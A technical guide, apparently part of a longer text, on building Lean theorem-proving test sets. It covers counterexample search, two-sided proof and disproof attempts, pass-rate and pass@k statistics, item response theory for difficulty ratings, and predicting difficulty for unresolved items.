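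A sample tests a conjecture only if it satisfies the hypotheses. If a hypothesis requires n to be a perfect square, about 1% of the numbers below 10,000 qualify, so 100 random samples from that range yield one test on average. Writing n as k² and sampling k ensures that every sample satisfies this hypothesis.

Lean cannot in general evaluate an inequality between real numbers. The builder can search for a counterexample outside Lean with rational or floating-point numbers, and then use Lean to check only the point where the inequality seems to fail.

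A simple search like this finds only some of the false statements. In the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the checker found 79 counterexamples, 55 of them among the 5,560 problems in FormalMATH.

Random testing helps little with a claim about all groups, because a random multiplication table almost never satisfies the group axioms. A finite model finder treats the table's entries as unknowns and gives a solver the axioms and the negated conclusion as constraints. For the claim that every group is commutative, such a tool can find the smallest counterexample, which has six elements. Isabelle's Nitpick works this way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that Lean's richer type system makes the method hard to adapt, though the tool Chako now connects Lean to the model finder Nunchaku.

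A finite model finder can't refute a claim that fails only for infinite objects. For example, every injective function from a finite set to itself is also surjective. On the natural numbers, the function that adds 1 is injective but never takes the value 0:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ (α : Type) (f : α → α),
    Function.Injective f → Function.Surjective f := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := h ℕ Nat.succ Nat.succ_injective 0
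  exact Nat.succ_ne_zero n hn
```

This negation covers only `Type`, the lowest of Lean's levels of types. Proving it is enough to refute a conjecture about every level, because a conjecture that holds at every level must hold at the lowest.

### AutoGraphForge's rounds of conjecture and refutation

In some fields, a stored collection of examples works better than random values. *AutoGraphForge*, presented in September 2026, tests rule-generated conjectures about graphs against 348,207 stored graphs, including every connected graph with two to nine vertices. The program has computed up to 59 properties of each graph in advance, so most tests only require looking up values in a table. If a conjecture passes these tests, the program tries further families of graphs and random ones. It then runs search algorithms that modify a graph step by step to increase the margin by which the graph violates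 the conjecture. A positive margin means the graph is a counterexample.

The program generates its conjectures from a much smaller table, which held 2,860 graphs at the start of the main run. Each counterexample is added to this table, so every conjecture in the next round is true of that graph. The rounds end when one produces no new counterexample.

The main run divided 45 graph quantities among five parallel jobs, which took five to nine rounds each. Together they added 3,425 counterexamples, 85% of them in the first round, and ended with 8,281 surviving conjectures. After the results were merged, graphs from one job refuted 1,413 conjectures (17%) that had survived in another. Removing 346 duplicates left 6,522.

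Conjectures that survive a search for counterexamples can still be false. Each job ran until it could find no more counterexamples, yet 17% of the remaining conjectures were false. A longer or more varied search would probably refute more of the 6,522.

The search algorithms contributed little. In an earlier single pass over 3,959 candidates, the program refuted 1,249, and all but six of the counterexamples came from stored graphs, standard families or random graphs. The algorithms were untuned, so they may be capable of more.

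*AutoGraphForge* is also connected to two provers, but the author has not yet evaluated them on the survivors. So far, one has proved two trivial inequalities, including that a graph's smallest degree is at most its largest. The 6,522 conjectures are therefore unresolved, except for a few that the author proved by hand, which have no Lean proofs.

A counterexample found outside Lean doesn't make an item "refuted" either, because the item still needs a Lean proof of its negation. The author warns that an apparent counterexample to a well-established conjecture almost always comes from a bug in the code that computes a graph's properties. Even with a real counterexample, the proof can be difficult if the graph is large, because Lean may have to verify something like the size of its largest independent set, so it is worth looking for a smaller counterexample before formalizing a large one.

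### Running a prover on both sides

When searches find nothing, a prover can try to prove both the statement and its negation. Xin and colleagues did this when they trained DeepSeek-Prover on translated competition problems, because a prover that tries only the original statement uses all its attempts whenever that statement is false. They ran the two proof searches at the same time, each limited to a fixed number of attempts, and stopped both as soon as either succeeded. They also added the proofs of negations to the training data.

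Xin and colleagues write the two searches as Γ ⊢ P and Γ ⊢ ¬P, where Γ stands for the hypotheses. Read literally, the second uses the wrong negation from the table above, because it keeps the hypotheses and negates only the conclusion. If the code follows the notation, the second search can't refute a statement that is true for some values and false for others. They also say that a proof of either P or ¬P conclusively shows the other to be unprovable. With this notation, that holds only if the hypotheses are consistent, which their contradiction test cannot guarantee.

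AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, also trained on machine translations of human problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a central "matcher" that selects problems and assigns them to agents to prove or disprove. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports a "disprove rate" of 50%, which presumably means half of the attempts target the negation. In the same paper, the matcher gives a weight of 1 to problems it classes as interesting, 0.1 to undecided ones, 0.001 to fully proved ones and 0 to disproved ones.

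A disproof removes a problem from AlphaProof's training, but an undecided problem continues to get some attempts. Each problem starts with a search budget of 250 simulations (steps of the proof search). The budget grows by 17% after every failure and reaches its cap of 16,000 after 27 failures.

A test builder could copy the growing budget, since short attempts prove or disprove the easy items and leave more computing time for the rest. Giving disproved problems zero weight suits training, but not a test that accepts disproofs.

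For each item, the builder should do the following.

1. Give the statement and its negation to the same prover, under the same time limits, and count only kernel-checked proofs.
2. Log the number of attempts on each side, including failed ones.
3. Stop the whole run if both sides ever succeed, because this almost certainly means that there is a bug in the checker or that the negation is wrong.

### An audit of unproved statements

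If a prover attempts only proofs, the statements it fails to prove can be mostly false. Dong and Ma examined 20 randomly chosen statements that STP, which does not attempt disproofs, had failed to prove. The statements came from Lean Workbook, a collection of human problems translated into Lean. STP had tried to prove each one about 1,500 times, with 32 attempts in each of 48 rounds.

Dong and Ma judged only 7 of the 20 translations to be provable, even though 16 were accurate. The other 13 were unprovable, often because the source had left out an assumption such as "a, b and c are positive".

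Trying a few small values would have refuted several of the 13. One is that if x + y + z = 3, then x² + y² + z² + 3 ≤ 2(1/x² + 1/y² + 1/z²), which fails for 2, 2 and −1. Another is that a + b + c ≤ (a²b² + b²c² + c²a²)/(abc) for all real numbers. This fails for 1, 1 and −1 but holds when all three are 1, so the wrong negation would not have shown it to be false.

Two of the seven "provable" statements are also false because of how Lean interprets them. One is that if a and b are different natural numbers and a + b divides a² + b², then ab + 4 ≤ gcd(a, b)⁴. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and for a = 0 and b = 1 the conclusion becomes 4 ≤ 1. The other contains the exponent 1/n, where n is a natural number. Lean rounds this down to 0 when n is 2 or more, and at n = 3 the statement becomes 3 < 64/27. At most five of the 20 are therefore provable.

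The corresponding figure for Liu and colleagues' machine-invented lemmas was 78%. Those lemmas had passed a language-model judge, so more of them were probably true. Each model also had at most three tries per lemma, which left many provable lemmas unproved. A failure to prove a statement is therefore little evidence about its truth unless one also knows where the statement came from and how much effort went into proving it.

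### How likely an unresolved item is to be true

Disproof attempts change what a failed proof attempt implies about a conjecture's truth. Suppose, for example, that half of 1,000 generated conjectures are true, and that the prover proves a true one with probability 0.6 and refutes a false one with probability 0.8.

| Attempts | Proved | Refuted | True but unresolved | False but unresolved | Share of unresolved that is true |
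|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs only | 300 | 0 | 200 | 500 | 29% |
| Both sides | 300 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

The same 200 true conjectures are left over in both cases. If only proofs are attempted, all 500 false ones are left over too, so a builder who kept the failures as "hard" items would have a set that is 71% false. Attempting disproofs as well removes 400 of the false ones.

In general, let *p* be the chance of proving a true item and *q* the chance of refuting a false one. After both searches fail,

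odds that the item is true = original odds × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)

In the example, the original odds that an item is true are 1 to 1. If the prover attempts only proofs, *q* is 0 and a failure lowers the odds to 0.4, a probability of 29%. If it also attempts refutations, failing at both raises the odds to 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, a probability of 67%. Failing at both therefore makes an item more likely to be true only if the prover is better at refuting false items than at proving true ones. These probabilities are averages over the batch, and a particular item may be much more or less likely to be true.

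Even when *p*, *q* and the original share of true statements are unknown, the numbers of proofs and refutations set limits on that share. If a two-sided run proves 30% of the statements and refutes 40%, then between 30% and 60% of the batch is true. With proofs alone, the range would be 30% to 100%.

Auditing a random sample of the unresolved items narrows the range further. If reviewers find that two-thirds of the sample is true, the estimate for the batch is 30% + 0.67 × 30%, or about 50%. Dong and Ma used this method for Lean Workbook. STP had proved 28.5% of the dataset, and from a sample of 20 unproved statements they estimated that between 38.7% and 68.5% of the whole dataset was provable, with 95% confidence. Their central estimate was about 54%, based on counting seven of the 20 as provable. Counting five would lower it to 46%.

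### Splitting the budget

The comparison above favors the two-sided run, which used twice as much computing time. Suppose instead that the builder can make only ten attempts per conjecture, that ten attempts on the correct side give the success rates above, and that every attempt on that side has the same chance of success.

| Proof attempts | Disproof attempts | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved | Share of unresolved that is true |
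|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 700 | 29% |
| 5 | 5 | 184 | 276 | 540 | 59% |
| 4 | 6 | 153 | 310 | 537 | 65% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 83% |

Splitting the attempts evenly between proof and disproof resolves 460 conjectures, compared with 300 when every attempt is a proof. The best split, four proof attempts and six disproof attempts, resolves only three more than the even split, so a builder who knows little about a new generator can divide the attempts equally. Real conjectures vary in difficulty, so later attempts on the same side usually resolve fewer of them than the first few, which is another reason to try both sides.

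When most of the conjectures are true, more of the attempts should go to proofs. If 90% are true, using all ten attempts on proofs resolves 540 of the 1,000, while an even split resolves only 386. A quick search for counterexamples before the prover starts raises the share of true conjectures by removing some of the false ones. For example, if half of a batch is true and the search refutes half of the false conjectures, two-thirds of those remaining are true. With the same chances per attempt, the best split is then seven proof attempts and three disproof attempts.

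The builder can start with the searches that take the least compute and split attempts evenly between proof and disproof on a few hundred statements, then shift attempts towards whichever resolves more. Some disproof attempts should continue even if they rarely succeed. Without them, false statements pile up among the unresolved ones, and the builder can notice this only through an audit.

### Language-model judgement as a prior

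Asking a language model whether a statement is true takes less computing time than running a prover, but the kernel can't check the model's answer, so the answer is only evidence, not proof. As a rough guide to how strong that evidence is, audits by Liu and colleagues imply that the judge they used accepted about 79% of the true statements and 35% of the false ones.

If a statement has an even chance of being true, acceptance by such a judge would raise that probability to about 70%, and rejection would lower it to about 24%. The verdict is therefore useful for deciding whether to try a proof or a disproof first, but not reliable enough for deleting statements.

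These odds should not simply be multiplied by those from a failed proof search, because the two errors may have the same cause. A model that fails to find the reason a theorem is true may both label it false and fail to prove it, as o3 did with the α-open theorem when it had to work in English. A builder can check for this by auditing some of the statements that the judge rejected and the prover failed to resolve.

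## Estimating difficulty from prover pass rates

The prover runs that separate true statements from false ones also give the first evidence of how hard each statement is. The pass rate is the share of attempts that yield a checked proof. A statement with 20 successes in 32 attempts is easy for that prover, while one with a single success is hard. The pass rate for a single statement is noisy, and it reflects the prover as much as the statement.

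### Difficult for which prover?

A statement's pass rate can depend on the prover, the budget and the library version. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, tested 14 provers and language models on university-level problems posed by people. The share proved ranged from 1.25% to 21.9%. Adding a search procedure to one of the models, without changing the model, raised its score from 11.3% to 16.6%.

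Provers also disagree about which statements are harder. Liu and colleagues sorted their machine-invented lemmas into three domains and found that the ranking of two leading models reversed between them:

| Prover | Foundational | Applied | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 27.4% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 22.4% | 15.3% | 18.6% |

For Goedel-Prover-V2, the abstract lemmas were much harder than the foundational ones. For GPT-5.1 they were only slightly harder.

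A low pass rate can also mean that the mathematics is easy but writing the proof in Lean is hard. *LEAP* (2026) describes a test of 60 olympiad-style problems that experts formalized by hand. With 128 attempts per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 20% of the basic set and 3.3% of the advanced set, although it could already solve such problems in ordinary mathematical language. The wording of a problem can also affect the pass rate. Yuan and colleagues had experts rewrite 30 problems so that they looked different but needed the same reasoning. For six problems, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved the original but not the rewritten version, and the reverse never happened.

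Besides the pinned Lean and Mathlib versions, each rating should therefore include the prover's version and settings, any tools or extra lemmas it had, the numbers of attempts and successes, and the limits on each attempt. Dong and Ma, for example, capped every generated proof at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so a theorem whose shortest proof is longer than that has a pass rate of zero in their setup, however many attempts the prover makes.

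### Pass rates and pass@k

If *c* of *n* independent attempts succeed, the estimated pass rate is *c*/*n*. Test results more often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. The standard estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the log are all failures. With 2 successes in 32 attempts and *k* = 8,

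C(30, 8) / C(32, 8) = (24 × 23) / (32 × 31) ≈ 0.56

so pass@8 is about 0.44. Putting the estimated pass rate of 1/16 into the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives 0.40 instead. That shortcut is too low on average, whereas the estimate above is unbiased. It needs *k* to be no larger than *n*, so 32 attempts cannot give a pass@128.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. After 2 successes in 32 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 0.8% to 21%, which corresponds to a pass@8 between 6% and 85%. The pass@8 estimate of 0.44 is therefore of little use for a single item. Averages of such estimates over several hundred items are useful because most of the noise cancels.

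Pass@k has to be computed for each item before averaging across items. Suppose a test has two items, one with a pass rate of 50% and one that the prover can never prove. Their pass@8 values are 0.996 and 0, which average to about 0.50. Applying the formula to the mean pass rate of 25% would give 0.90.

Dong and Ma's prover STP solved 61.2% of the miniF2F test problems with 128 attempts each, 65.0% with 3,200 and 67.6% with 25,600. If all the problems had the same pass rate, a prover that solved 61% of them in 128 attempts would solve practically all of them in 3,200. The share solved grew so slowly because pass rates vary enormously between problems, and many are at or near zero.

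Runs logged during truth sorting usually stop at the first proof, so dividing one success by the number of attempts overstates the pass rate on average. For an item with a true pass rate of 10%, this estimate averages 26%. To avoid this bias, the builder can fix the number of attempts in advance or stop at a later success. If the run stops at the *r*-th success, on attempt *t*, then (*r* − 1)/(*t* − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate. For example, a third success on attempt 40 gives 2/39, or about 5%.

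### What zero successes can mean

When all *n* attempts fail, the estimated pass rate is zero, as is estimated pass@k for every *k*. An upper bound is more informative. If the true pass rate is *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the exact 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 8.9% for 32 failed attempts. The "rule of three" approximates it as 3/*n*, here 9.4%.

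A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a distribution describing which pass rates are plausible before any attempts. With a flat prior, which treats all pass rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, *n* failures in *n* attempts give a Beta(1, *n* + 1) distribution with mean 1/(*n* + 2). After 32 failures, the mean is 1/34, or about 2.9%.

| Failures, no successes | 95% upper bound | Mean with flat prior | Chance that a 1% item gives this result |
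|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 10% | 92% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 2.9% | 72% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.004% |

The last column shows why 32 failures in 32 attempts can't distinguish a hard statement from an impossible one. A prover with a 1% chance of proving a statement on each attempt will fail all 32 attempts 72% of the time, and it will always fail if the statement is false. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, 32 failures raise the probability that the statement is impossible only from 50% to 58%. It takes 299 failures in a row to rule out a 1% pass rate with 95% confidence and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%, and no number of failures rules out every positive pass rate.

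The flat prior also greatly overestimates the pass rate of statements that a prover has already failed to prove. In an experiment with Isabelle, Dong and Ma generated 2.5 million proofs for 79,000 unproved statements translated from human problems. Only 131 were correct, about one in 19,000. A flat prior would predict a rate that low only after about 19,000 failures per statement, but the whole experiment produced 300 million proofs, fewer than 4,000 per statement. Many of the statements were probably false, which makes their pass rate exactly zero, and a flat prior gives no weight to that value.

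A single successful attempt gives the builder a checked proof and moves the item from unresolved to proved. An unresolved item therefore cannot have a positive measured pass rate, and estimating its difficulty requires other evidence. The builder also has to keep the proofs private if the items are to remain a fair test.

For a false statement, difficulty should be estimated from the pass rate on its negation. A solver that isn't told whether the statement is true will use some of its attempts on the wrong side. If 2 of 32 attempts at the correct side succeed, a solver that splits eight attempts equally between the statement and its negation has a 0.24 chance of success, compared with 0.44 if all eight go to the correct side.

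### STP's band, and noise at its edges

Dong and Ma wanted conjectures that their prover could only just prove. The prover attempted each machine-generated conjecture 32 times, and they kept those it proved one to eight times, a pass rate above 0 and at most 1/4. The lower limit ensures that each kept conjecture has a proof, and the upper limit removes easy ones. *Pythagoras-Prover* describes a similar rule for a training stage, which keeps problems solved in one to five of eight attempts.

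With so few attempts, luck decides many cases near the limits. These are the chances that an item ends up in STP's band:

| True pass rate | Chance of 1 to 8 successes in 32 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 25% | 59% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 40% | 6% |

At the lower edge of the band, chance decides which equally difficult conjectures are kept. Of 1,000 conjectures with a true pass rate of 1%, about 275 would get in, and the other 725 would look the same as false statements because every proof attempt failed. At the upper edge, a third of the conjectures with a true pass rate of 30% would get in although they are too easy. Estimates from eight attempts are noisier still. Under the rule in *Pythagoras-Prover*, a problem that the prover solves 80% of the time has a 20% chance of being kept, and one that it solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance of being dropped because all eight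 attempts fail.

This does little harm in training, where the next round brings new problems. For a test set, the builder should make more attempts at items near the limits. Near a pass rate of 25%, an estimate from 32 attempts has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 470 attempts. The published rating should come from fresh attempts, because selecting items by a noisy estimate of their pass rate biases that estimate.

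More attempts are practical with a small prover. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models*, report that 128 attempts at each of 488 theorems took 39.3 hours with a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 graphics processor. This is about 2.3 seconds per attempt. At that speed, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 statements would take 200 hours, and 470 attempts at each of 500 borderline items would take another 150.

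A test should also cover more than one narrow band of difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) proves that if a system improves only in a range of difficulty where the test has no items, no number of repeated attempts can reliably detect the improvement. A test made only of items in STP's band could therefore miss progress on harder statements. It would be better to keep some items from every range, including unresolved ones, and label them by range.

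### Several provers on one scale

Using several provers makes a rating less dependent on the habits of one. The simplest summary is the mean pass rate, but it is misleading when different provers have attempted different items. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, handles this by estimating the ability of each prover and the difficulty of each item together. In its one-parameter form, the probability that prover *j* proves item *i* in one attempt is

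Pr = σ(θ_*j* − *b*_*i*), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

where θ_*j* is the prover's ability and *b*_*i* the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Suppose that results on shared items put prover A at ability 0 and prover B at 2. A proves item X in 10% of its attempts, and B proves item Y at the same rate. Neither prover has tried the other item. The estimated difficulties are nevertheless 2.2 for X and 4.2 for Y. The model predicts that B would prove X in 45% of its attempts and that A would prove Y in 1.5%.

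Sun and colleagues prefer this method to the mean failure rate because a strong model's failure is better evidence that an item is hard than a weak model's failure. Their argument applies when models have attempted different items. If every prover makes the same number of attempts at every item, the one-parameter model ranks the items as their mean pass rates do, because an item's estimated difficulty then depends only on its number of successes. The one-parameter model still provides a scale on which differences are comparable, and it predicts how likely each prover is to succeed on each item.

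A two-parameter version also estimates how sharply each item separates strong provers from weak ones. This can change the ranking, but it needs more data. Sun and colleagues fitted both versions to 25 benchmarks, none of them in Lean. The simpler version scored better on 21 of them under a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Fitting the two-parameter version caused numerical problems on the other four. Versions that model several kinds of ability were also mostly unstable.

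For most of the benchmarks, the study used 12 models, chosen to cover a wide range of ability, with up to 32 attempts per item. Leaving out any one model barely changed the estimates, and the average correlation with the full estimates was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. But the estimates being compared had 11 of the 12 models in common, so this does not show that 12 different models would produce the same ratings.

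A more useful check for a Lean test is the inversion rate, the share of comparisons in which a stronger model does worse on an item than a weaker one. Sun and colleagues accepted rates of up to 30%. Liu and colleagues' lemmas would probably produce many inversions, because Goedel-Prover-V2 did better than GPT-5.1 on foundational lemmas and much worse on abstract ones. A single ability score for each prover cannot describe that pattern. It would help to fit each domain separately and to publish each prover's pass rates alongside the combined rating.

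### Psychometric ratings for Lean theorems

Zhang and colleagues used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of the 488 miniF2F theorems, which are translations of human problems. Four provers each attempted every theorem 128 times. The estimates were too close together to be useful, which the researchers attribute to having only four provers, far fewer than the number of people who usually take an exam.

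They switched to a direct formula. It takes the mean pass rate *P* over the four provers, applies a small correction for which provers succeeded, and defines difficulty as −*P*/(1 − *P*), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The correction is meant to lower a theorem's difficulty if more provers, or weaker ones, have proved it. As printed, the formula subtracts the correction from *P*, which raises the difficulty instead.

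The formula also gives too little weight to differences among hard theorems. They wanted the step from a 1% to a 10% pass rate to count for more than the step from 60% to 70%, but on their scale before rescaling, the first step is 0.10 and the second is 0.83. Taking the logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*), as item response theory does, would make the steps 2.4 and 0.44. This flaw affects the distances between theorems but not their order.

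The order predicts how other provers perform. Zhang and colleagues divided the theorems into four levels and tested six further models with 128 attempts per theorem. On average, these models proved 71% of level 1, 39% of level 2, 10% of level 3 and 0.3% of level 4. Three of the six are closely related to the strongest prover used for the ratings, which makes agreement more likely. But Qwen2.5-Coder, which is not closely related to that prover, shows the same order, proving 59%, 11%, 2% and 0% of the theorems at the four levels.

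Human difficulty ratings did much worse. People had graded 260 of the original problems on a five-level scale, and the six models proved 46%, 47%, 46%, 43% and 42% of the problems at each level, from easiest to hardest. These grades measure how hard a problem is for a student, who does not have to write Lean and cannot call `norm_num`.

Level 4 consists of the 127 theorems that none of the four provers proved in a combined 512 attempts. All of them get the maximum difficulty of 1, so the scale doesn't distinguish among a quarter of the theorems. Item response theory doesn't solve this. The best-fitting difficulty of a theorem with no successes is infinite. Adding a prior makes the estimate finite, but the prior largely determines how far it lies above the hardest proved theorems.

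Provers that fail for the same reasons add less information than the same number of independent provers. They may share training data or a base model, or all need a lemma that Mathlib lacks. The design effect from the discussion of duplicates gives a rough estimate of the loss. If the errors of five provers have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the five give about as much information as 5 / (1 + 0.6 × 4), or about 1.5, independent provers.

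Liu and colleagues call their seven models "highly orthogonal" because together they proved 37.4% of the lemmas, while the best one alone proved 19.4%. The combined total would have been about 58% if the models' successes had been independent, and 19.4% if the weaker models had proved only lemmas that the best one also proved. The models therefore overlap considerably, but far from completely. A builder with a fixed budget would do better to choose provers with different training than several versions of the same one.

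### Cost to first proof

Pass@k assumes that attempts are identical and independent. An agent's attempts are neither, because the agent reads Lean's error messages, searches the library and revises its earlier work. Liu and colleagues, for example, count an initial attempt and up to two repairs as one sequence, so their results are not pass@3 figures.

For agents, a more natural measure of difficulty is how many tokens or how much computing time or money the agent uses before the kernel accepts a proof. Prices change quickly, so the log should record tokens and time as well as money. If attempts are independent and each uses an amount *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected total is *a*/*p*. At 10 cents per attempt, an item with a pass rate of 1/16 would cost $1.60 on average.

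Runs that reach the spending limit without a proof need careful treatment. Suppose an agent makes five fresh runs on one item, each with a limit of $100. Three produce a proof, at costs of $4, $9 and $30, and the other two reach the limit.

| Summary | Result | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the successful runs | $14 | Too low, because it ignores the failures |
| Median of all five runs | $30 | Valid, because more than half succeeded |
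| Total spending divided by proofs | $81 | Valid if each dollar has the same chance of success |

The third figure is $243 divided by 3. Its assumption is doubtful for agents, which may get stuck on a bad approach, so the median is safer when it exists. If most runs fail, the builder can report only that the median exceeds $100. The builder can also treat each complete run as one attempt if the agent keeps no memory between runs. The pass rate here is then 3 of 5 at a budget of $100, and all the earlier formulas apply.

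Results from 2026 show that provers' success depends strongly on budget and tools. *Formal Conjectures* reports scores on a fixed set of 100 statements. Half are research problems with known solutions, and the rest are mostly simpler supporting facts.

| System | Setting | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 1,000 search simulations | 43.1% |
| AlphaProof | 16,000 search simulations | 48.7% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | One answer, no tools | 26.5% |
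| GPT 5.6 Luna | With Lean tools | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | One answer, no tools | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | With Lean tools | 68.0% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Agent, up to $100 per problem | 66.0% |

AlphaProof's larger search used 16 times as much compute as its smaller one and scored 5.6 percentage points higher. The smaller search took about 0.05 hours per problem on Google's TPU chips, or 5 hours for the whole set and 0.12 hours per proof. The larger one took about 80 hours for the set. The additional 75 hours yielded 5.6 more proofs on average, at about 13 hours each, over 100 times the average for the smaller search. Because the compute needed per proof varies so widely, it makes sense to group items by cost in factors of ten, such as under $1, $1 to $10 and $10 to $100. These scores, like the spending curve in *OEIS Open*, describe the set as a whole, so they don't show the cost of proving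 any particular item.

Tools can make an item easier to prove without making its mathematics any easier. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the Codex agent proved 21 problems that its underlying model, GPT-5.4, had failed to prove alone. Most of the successful agent proofs were short and direct, and only seven of Codex's chained three or more intermediate results. The agents seem to have gained mainly by finding the right library theorem or a simpler way to write the argument in Lean. An item that is hard for a model without tools may therefore be easy for an agent.

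### How quickly ratings go out of date

Ratings from small provers of 2025 are poor predictors of how current systems will perform. *Pythagoras-Prover* presents a 4-billion-parameter model that solves 86.1% of the miniF2F test problems in 32 attempts, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model with 671 billion parameters, solves 82.4%. Zhang and colleagues' four provers were weaker still, and the best proved 59% of the full collection in 128 attempts. Current systems solve over 99% of miniF2F, so they can prove nearly all the theorems that are rated maximally difficult on this scale.

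Item response theory can be used to estimate how pass rates in a band like STP's would change with a stronger prover. If a new prover is three logits more able than the one that rated the items, pass rates between 3% (one success in 32) and 25% rise to between 39% and 87%. With eight attempts, the new prover would prove even the hardest of these items 98% of the time. This assumes that the order of difficulty stays the same, which is unlikely if the new prover has different training or can use tools.

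A new Mathlib version can also make items easier, so the builder should rerun the tactic portfolio and repeat the difficulty ratings after each upgrade.

Weak provers are still useful for removing easy items, because a stronger system will usually prove whatever they can. To rate the remaining items, the builder needs at least one current system, run with the tools and budget that test-takers will have. It also helps to set aside some proved items of varied difficulty as anchors and run every new prover on them. The anchors put old and new ratings on the same scale and show when the order of difficulty has changed too much for the old ratings to be worth keeping.

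## Predicting difficulty when every attempt has failed

Pass rates cannot rank the items that no prover has proved or refuted, because all of them have a pass rate of zero. These are the items a builder most wants to rank, since they are the most likely to challenge a stronger system.

Whether a model's other attempts at a problem succeeded helps predict whether a given attempt will. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) covers 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, and predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's other answers to the same problem. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other answer. AUROC is the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Among problems where every attempt has failed, this predictor gives every problem the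 same score and is no better than guessing.

The length of a known proof is another good predictor of difficulty, but an unresolved conjecture has no proof to measure. In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025), almost all the Mathlib theorems that the tool LeanHammer could prove had human proofs of one or two lines.

The leftover items are also a mixture of true statements, false ones and perhaps a few that are independent of Lean's axioms. A builder therefore needs to predict how much effort it would take to prove or disprove an item, and to allow for the chance that no amount would be enough.

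### Asking a language model

*FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) automatically translated tests that programmers had written for Python code into 9,415 Lean items. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each item and predicted whether an AI agent could complete the proofs, labelling 38% of the items easy and 62% hard. Three stronger models then tried 100 items of each kind and solved, on average, 70% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones.

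The labels are only slightly informative. If these rates hold for the whole collection, the models would solve about 57% of it. Predicting success for every item would then be right 57% of the time, compared with 58% for following the labels, whose AUROC would be about 0.60. Dougherty and colleagues report that about 70% of the predictions were correct for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models. Perhaps the other two solved more of the items labelled hard, in which case the labels were already becoming outdated.

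The labels may also partly measure length. An item in FVSpec contains eight theorems on average, and a model has to settle all of them to solve it. Items labelled hard tend to have longer Lean files, which give a model more chances to fail. A set with one theorem per item would lose that part of the signal.

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EvolProver*, used a language model to drop easy problems from machine-made variations of known theorems. The prompt supplies the Lean statement with an English description and lists four signs of low difficulty:

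- simple calculations
- simple algebraic manipulations
- linear equations in one variable that take one step to solve
- inequalities with an easy sum-of-squares proof

Tian and colleagues report no accuracy for this filter. All four criteria describe easy problems, so the prompt cannot be used to tell a hard problem from a very hard one. The tactic portfolio would catch many of the easy problems anyway. When the team later selected problems for reinforcement learning, they kept those with measured pass rates above 0 and below 1/2.

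The prompt "how hard is this?" is ambiguous because it could refer to difficulty for humans or to the model's own success rate, which *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) treats as separate things to predict. A better prompt names a prover and a budget and asks for the probability that this prover resolves the item. The answers may still be coarse. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which used economics exam tasks, models recognized the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success.

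### Using the generator's settings

Some rule-based generators have a parameter that should control difficulty, which would allow problems to be ranked without attempting any of them. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Busy Beaver problems. Each problem gives a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, and asks for a proof that, when started on a blank tape, it halts or runs forever. The parameter is the machine's number of states.

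The generator can determine which answer is correct. For small numbers of states, mathematicians have established the longest run of any machine that halts, so a machine that runs longer never halts. Therefore, none of the unresolved items in such a family is false.

Three provers solved none of the problems. These are the results for the other six, as the number solved out of 50 with 16 attempts each:

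| Prover | 1 state | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 34 | 30 | 26 | 25 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 26 | 21 | 26 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| o4-mini | 19 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| o3 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Total (of 300) | 124 | 99 | 103 | 102 |

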